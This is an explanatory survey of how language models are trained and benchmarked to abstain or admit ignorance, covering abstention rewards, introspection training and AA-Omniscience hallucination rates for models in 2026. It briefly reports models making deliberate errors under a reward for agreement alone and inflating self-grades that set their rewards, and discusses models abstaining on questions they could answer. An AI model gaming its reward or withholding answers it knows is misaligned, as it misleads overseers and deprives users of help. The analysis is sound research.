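Other researchers reward the model for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering is better when the probability p of being right is greater than (1 + r)/2. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises this threshold from 50% to 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) confirms experimentally that the size of this reward controls how much accuracy a model gives up to make fewer false statements. In *TruthRL* (2025), rewarding only right answers soon reduced abstention almost to zero, while a reward that distinguished right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserved it.

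The threshold formula does not apply exactly to training, because these methods usually generate a group of replies to each question and reward each reply relative to the rest of its group. As *KARL* (2026) describes, if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always get a higher relative reward, however small the penalty for being wrong. Such groups are common early in training, when the model still gets many questions wrong. The model can then learn to abstain on nearly everything, leaving too few right answers to learn from, which *KARL* calls an "abstention trap".

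*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search for information. The researchers first measure how often the model can answer each question. They then give a larger reward for abstaining on questions it usually gets wrong, and reduce the reward when it abstains too often overall. The reward therefore depends on what that model can answer, and not only on which questions are hard in general.

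### Training on separate questions about answers and knowledge

Park and colleagues also used their pairs of separate questions, one asking for an answer and one asking whether the model knows it, to train self-knowledge directly. They gave one point for a right answer and another for a correct report of whether the model knew it. If they had rewarded only agreement between the two replies, a model could have got a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it did not know. Because right answers also earn a point, a model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

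They used an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters. It scores each copy on both kinds of question, averages the changes with more weight on those that scored well, and repeats the process. They measured the result with d′, which is higher when a model says "I know" more often for questions it answers correctly than for those it gets wrong. It ignores any general tendency to say yes or no. The published figures also imply rates for axiom 4 (saying "I know" when the answer is right) and axiom 5 (saying "I don't know" when it is wrong):

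| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Axiom 4 before | Axiom 4 after | Axiom 5 before | Axiom 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 58% | 58% | 50% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 23% | 71% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 48% | 81% | 76% | 53% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 20% | 69% | 81% | 67% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 17% | 73% | 88% | 61% |

All five models became better at distinguishing what they knew from what they did not, reaching a d′ similar to that of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet the negative-introspection rate (axiom 5) fell in four of them. Before training, those four said "I don't know" to most questions, so they usually reported their ignorance correctly, but the reports were uninformative because they also covered many questions the models could answer. Training made them claim knowledge more often. For the 7-billion-parameter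 Qwen model, confident errors rose from 12% to 19% of all questions, although the share of its claims to know that were true also rose, from 67% to 73%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid confident errors would have to penalise them more heavily than this reward does.

The training carried over to a prompt format that it had not included, a question with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly chose between answering and abstaining on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

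The researchers also tested whether the models had only learned to recognise familiar names. They taught the smallest Qwen model some facts about invented events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to report what it knows. Its d′ for the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that its reports depend on what it has stored. After training, the model answered 51.1% of these questions correctly, but only 49.0% of its reports about whether it knew the answer were correct, compared with the 48.9% it would score by always saying "I don't know". If every report was a yes or a no, the model must have said "I know" for fewer than 3% of the questions it could answer. The rise in d′ therefore depends on very few replies, which makes this test much weaker evidence than the others.

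### A failed experiment with a small model

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a preregistered experiment by Cacioli on the model Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers, and this confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). Cacioli had it answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, rising in steps from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to give its most frequent answer followed by the target confidence.

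The plan excluded questions on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell to 0.51, no better than chance, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.77, compared with 0.70 for a measure based on token probabilities. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC stayed at 0.50, so the model trained on the unshuffled targets had learned more than a format. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test not used in the training, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

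The second model reported almost only two levels of confidence, 5% and 95%, each for about half of its answers. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% confidence and 77% of those it gave 95%. If 5% counts as "I don't know", its negative-introspection rate was about 77%. But accuracy on trivia had again fallen by more than seven points, so the training changed the answers as well as the reports. The result comes from one small model and one training run.

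### When a model learns new facts

When an engineer tells the heating program that the pump is faulty, its next report of ignorance changes automatically. A language model's reports don't necessarily keep up with its knowledge. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model on new facts affects its judgement of its own knowledge.

The experiment used seven open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It measured each model's accuracy before and after the training, and both times asked the model whether it could answer each question correctly. Accuracy rose in all seven, by 2 to 12 percentage points. The AUROC of the self-judgement fell in six and rose by 0.004 in the seventh. In five of the six, the drop was small, between 0.016 and 0.042. In Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, which is almost chance, so the model lost nearly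 all of its ability to judge whether it could answer correctly.

Some models began to say they could not answer questions they now got right. Others, mainly the larger ones, said more often that they could answer questions they got wrong. Fu and colleagues repaired this damage by also training the models to judge themselves after they had learned the new facts. This raised AUROC above its original level in all seven models and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

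Their own remedy trains two separate sets of changes to the parameters, one for facts and one for self-judgement. It has three stages:

1. The model answers a question in its own words, and the researchers replace only the wrong part. If it names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, they put in Jane Austen and train the model on those two words alone. This disturbs the rest of the model less than training on a complete new answer.
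2. They save copies of the model as it learns. The second set of changes then learns to predict, for each copy, whether that copy can answer a given question. The right prediction for the same question can differ between an early copy and a late one, so the model cannot succeed by memorising which questions are easy.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model reasons briefly, states whether it can answer, and then gives an answer or explains why it cannot. The reward covers both the judgement and what follows it.

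The main test trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and then used 1,000 others. Ordinary training on the facts reduced accuracy on the other questions from 67% to 55%, and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.52. The three stages gave these results on the same 1,000 questions:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Says it can answer, when right | Says it cannot, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.69 | 88% | 32% |
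| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.60 | 72% | 40% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.77 | 81% | 52% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.81 | 82% | 57% |

The negative-introspection rate, in the last column, rose from 32% to 57%. For 43% of the questions it got wrong, the model still reported that it could answer. An existing confidence-training method reached the same AUROC of 0.81 on a model that had learned no new facts, though with lower accuracy. With the remedy, the model can therefore learn new facts and still judge its own knowledge as well as the existing method allowed before it learned them.

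A model's self-judgement can get worse when the model is updated. Fu and colleagues added new facts in three rounds. The self-judgement's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 by the third round when they trained it once and then froze it, but stayed at 0.80 when they retrained it each round. Developers who regularly update a deployed model should therefore re-measure its reports after each update, even if its answers have improved.

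### Whether answers and self-assessments should have to agree

A developer might go further and require that a model never keep an answer it judges unjustified. Agolli describes an agent that examines a piece of software and reasons soundly to the correct conclusion that it has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record then finds no specific error but warns that investigations of this kind usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning but still believes its conclusion.

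Philosophers call this condition epistemic akrasia. The agent believes p but also believes that its evidence does not justify believing p. Stalnaker's system rules this out if knowledge requires justification, because an agent in that system believes that it knows whatever it believes. The agent's first belief comes from the software's code, which is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether there is a flaw. Its second belief comes from the warning, which is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether the agent reasoned well.

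Many philosophers consider akrasia irrational, but they disagree about what should change. Some hold that the warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent should give up the conclusion. Others hold that a rational person cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires, so a misleading warning should not affect the conclusion, and the agent should drop its judgement that the conclusion is unjustified. Still others accept that separate evidence can justify the conclusion and the judgement, and that the agent may hold both. They have to explain why the agent may not then dismiss every warning by arguing that its conclusion is true and the warning must therefore be misleading.

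Agolli thinks the best argument for deferring to the self-assessment avoids this dispute. An agent that cannot tell good warnings from bad ones needs a general policy, and deferring is the best one if warnings are usually right. In his invented example, a reviewer has warned against 1,000 conclusions, of which only 100 are sound. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point and keeping an unsound one loses one, so keeping them all scores 100 − 900 = −800, while giving them all up scores 0.

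This argument fails if the agent has some other indication of which warnings are misleading. With its internal signal, the agent in the example keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. If it had to give up the 101 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, it would keep only 38 sound ones and one unsound one, and its score would fall to 37.

Obeying the self-assessment does harm even though it is right 92% of the time. The rule matters only where there is a conflict, and the self-assessment is wrong on 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions, so its overall success rate does not show how often it is right in those cases.

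The self-assessment is still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose the agent passes its conclusions on to other people, with sound and unsound ones scored as before, and loses 0.2 points for each one it checks first. Passing on all 140 without checking scores 50. If the agent checks only the 101 disputed conclusions and drops those that fail, it scores 37 on the approved ones and 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 on the disputed ones, a total of 73.8.

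Agolli also compares two groups of agents to show that the conflict alone cannot settle which attitude should change. In both groups, the agents keep 140 of 1,000 conclusions and their self-assessments reject all 1,000, of which 100 are sound. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are sound. In the second, only 45 are. There are two simple ways to force agreement:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
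| Score for conclusions, before | 50 | −50 |
| Score if agents give up what they reject | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments, before | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments if they approve whatever the agent keeps | 950 | 850 |

Both groups have the same number of conflicts, but each way of reaching agreement improves one group and harms the other. Rewarding agreement alone would treat all four changes as equally successful.

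There is some evidence that real training can worsen either a model's answers or its self-assessments. Park and colleagues found that rewarding agreement alone led to deliberate errors, as they had feared. Agolli cites a study in which models that reviewed their own work without outside feedback changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In another, models whose own grades determined their rewards gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate. The rewards used by Park and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by checking both the model's answers and its judgement against an answer key.

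Agolli proposes letting a self-assessment overrule a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves results among the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep. The example uses invented numbers and assumes a signal that detects sound reasoning, whereas existing studies of models measure whether answers are correct. Under the example's scoring, keeping any of these conclusions is worthwhile only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound reasoning. Few of the confidence signals measured so far separate right from wrong answers that sharply, so deferring to a reliable warning may still be the better policy for most current models. A developer can test this by checking a sample of the cases in which a model keeps an answer that its self-assessment rejects.

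## How publicly available models behave

Most of the training experiments used open models with no more than 32 billion parameters. Companies publish little about how they train the most widely used models to abstain, so public evidence about these models comes mainly from asking them hard questions and counting how often they guess.

### The AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative publications and revised or removed ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Models cannot search the web during the test. The prompt tells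 them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

Another language model then sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies only that it is not certain of the value, the reply counts as not attempted.

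Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The test has three main measures:

- Accuracy is c / (c + p + i + a).
- The hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a). Of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer.
- The net score is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a). A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so guessing pays only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

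Subtracting the hallucination rate from 100% gives an approximate negative-introspection rate, which is how often a system says it does not know when it cannot answer a question. The result is slightly too high because a partial answer, such as "25", lowers the hallucination rate just as an abstention would, even though the model has not admitted ignorance.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It leaves out questions that had become too easy and those already published, adds new ones, and corrects others that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

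### Results from autumn 2026

On the new version, leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The online ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Those two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 57% (51% to 63% allowing for rounding).

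The other missing values in the table follow from the published ones in the same way:

| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Negative-introspection rate (at most) | Right, of answers right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 43% | 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | not given | not given | not given | 59% | 41% | not given |
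| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 89% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 96% | 96% |

The last column counts every answer as a claim to know, so it corresponds to the rate for axiom T. This is reasonable when the prompt asks for an answer only if the model is confident. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable 5.2's, so it was probably between 65% and 79%. If so, Astra gave wrong answers to between 12% and 21% of all the questions.

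Fable 5.2 seems to guess slightly more often than Opus 5.5 when it lacks the answer, but its answers are more reliable because it lacks the answer less often. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the last column, since the hallucination rate alone could lead them to choose the wrong model.

For the same reason, a higher hallucination rate does not always mean more wrong answers. On the new version, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the share of questions not answered correctly had fallen from 35% to 30%, wrong answers would have stayed at about 18% of all questions. Nobody can tell whether users now see more errors without knowing both models' accuracy.

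### Caution and self-knowledge

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by abstaining on questions it could have answered. Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, it guesses wrongly 200 times and abstains 200 times, so its hallucination rate is 200/400, or 50%. If it also abstains on 200 of the questions it can answer, there are now 600 questions it doesn't answer correctly, and the rate falls to 200/600, or 33%, although the model is no better at recognising what it does not know.

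Some very small models have low rates, probably because they abstain on nearly everything. Models of this size cannot store many specialised facts. LFM3-1.7B is third on the current list with 8%, just behind two Gemini models, and MiniCPM5-1B was first on an earlier Artificial Analysis list with 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score, since a model that never answered would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. A score of 0 would be far below today's leading models, which score between 46 and 67.

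Unnecessary abstention alone does not explain Argon's 4%. Suppose Argon could have answered as many questions as Fable 5.2, 79% of the total. Its wrong answers, about 2% of the total, would then make up a tenth of the questions it could not answer, so its negative-introspection rate would still be about 90%. But its rate for axiom 4 would be only 61%, because it gave right answers to 48% of the total when it could have given them to 79%. The published figures do not show how many answers Argon could have given but withheld, so they do not establish how well it satisfies axiom 4.

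Argon's abstentions were far from random. It was right on 96% of the questions it answered, and no model comes close to that accuracy on the whole test. If it had chosen at random which questions to answer, it would have been no more accurate than if it had answered them all. Argon seems to separate right from wrong answers much better than GPT-4o did in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, but that study used multiple-choice questions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

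Argon probably declines to answer some questions it could answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy on the older question set was 50%, five percentage points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier and generally weaker Google model. Argon may have stored fewer of these facts, but more likely its developers made it more cautious.

OpenAI's models improved without such a loss. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points to 63%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%. Most of that fall came from more abstentions or partial answers.

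The better approach depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the older set, Argon and GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal net scores, 42 and 43. For every 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, which suits a confidence threshold of 75%, Argon would have scored about 28 and Astra about 6. Argon would therefore be better for someone who cannot check the answers, though someone looking for ideas to check might prefer Astra.

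### How stable the figures are

Between the two versions of the test, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Neither model was new, so the difference probably comes from the questions or the grading. One possible reason is that the older version contained more faulty questions, which account for a larger share of the measured errors when a model is more reliable. If 5% of the questions had a wrong or ambiguous official answer, they could have caused most of Argon's apparent errors, which occurred on 7% or 8% of all questions, but only a minority of Astra's.

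Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was also higher with more reasoning effort, rising from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. This fits the suggestion that when a model lacks a fact, further reasoning may only help it justify a guess. Fable 5.2 shows no clear change. Its accuracy and net score imply a rate between 57% and 59% at each of its three highest effort settings, though rounding could hide a small difference.

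The developers have not explained these differences in enough detail for outsiders to identify their cause, and the scores are compatible with three explanations. Google may have rewarded abstention more heavily in training, or Gemini 4 may have better internal signals of its own errors. Gemini 4 may also more closely follow the instruction to abstain, in which case it could guess more when ordinary users don't give that instruction.

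They also do not show whether the abstentions depend on the model's own state or only on how obscure the subject is. Researchers could test this by counting how often Argon abstains on questions that it can answer and most other models cannot. The test would require results for each question and, for some questions, repeated attempts in which the model has to answer.

### Developers' own figures

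Developers use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the first archived copy of its announcement listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found that by that evening OpenAI had changed this to 2% and had reduced the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It later changed the measure again.

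Astra's figure on AA-Omniscience was 51%. Part of the gap between this and OpenAI's figures may arise because AA-Omniscience excludes correct answers from the denominator. But Astra still answered 19% of all questions wrongly, more than four times OpenAI's first figure and about nine times its second. The remaining difference must have other causes, such as easier questions, access to search, or counting individual claims instead of whole answers. Both measures rank Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol, but they give very different impressions of how often a user will see a false statement.

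Neither measure tests calibration, since a decision to answer shows only that the model's confidence was high enough, not how high it was. On another test, HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis asks models for a confidence score with each answer but reports only accuracy. Abstention is therefore much better documented than stated confidence for the newest models.

### What users take from an answer

A model's report of ignorance helps only if readers understand how much doubt it expresses. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. When the models gave their usual explanations, readers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

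The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates came closer to the model's own, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal confidence therefore contained information that readers needed but that the usual explanations did not convey. This failure of self-expression can mislead people even when the model's internal confidence is well calibrated.

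AA-Omniscience cannot detect this kind of improvement, because it counts a reply as not attempted only if the reply gives no answer. "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not sure" would presumably count as a wrong answer, just as "28.0" would, even though it warns the reader. The prompt discourages such replies, but in ordinary use they are often the most helpful ones, because they give both a likely answer and the doubt about it. A model that expressed doubt about the answers it is least sure of could therefore mislead fewer people with no change in its hallucination rate.
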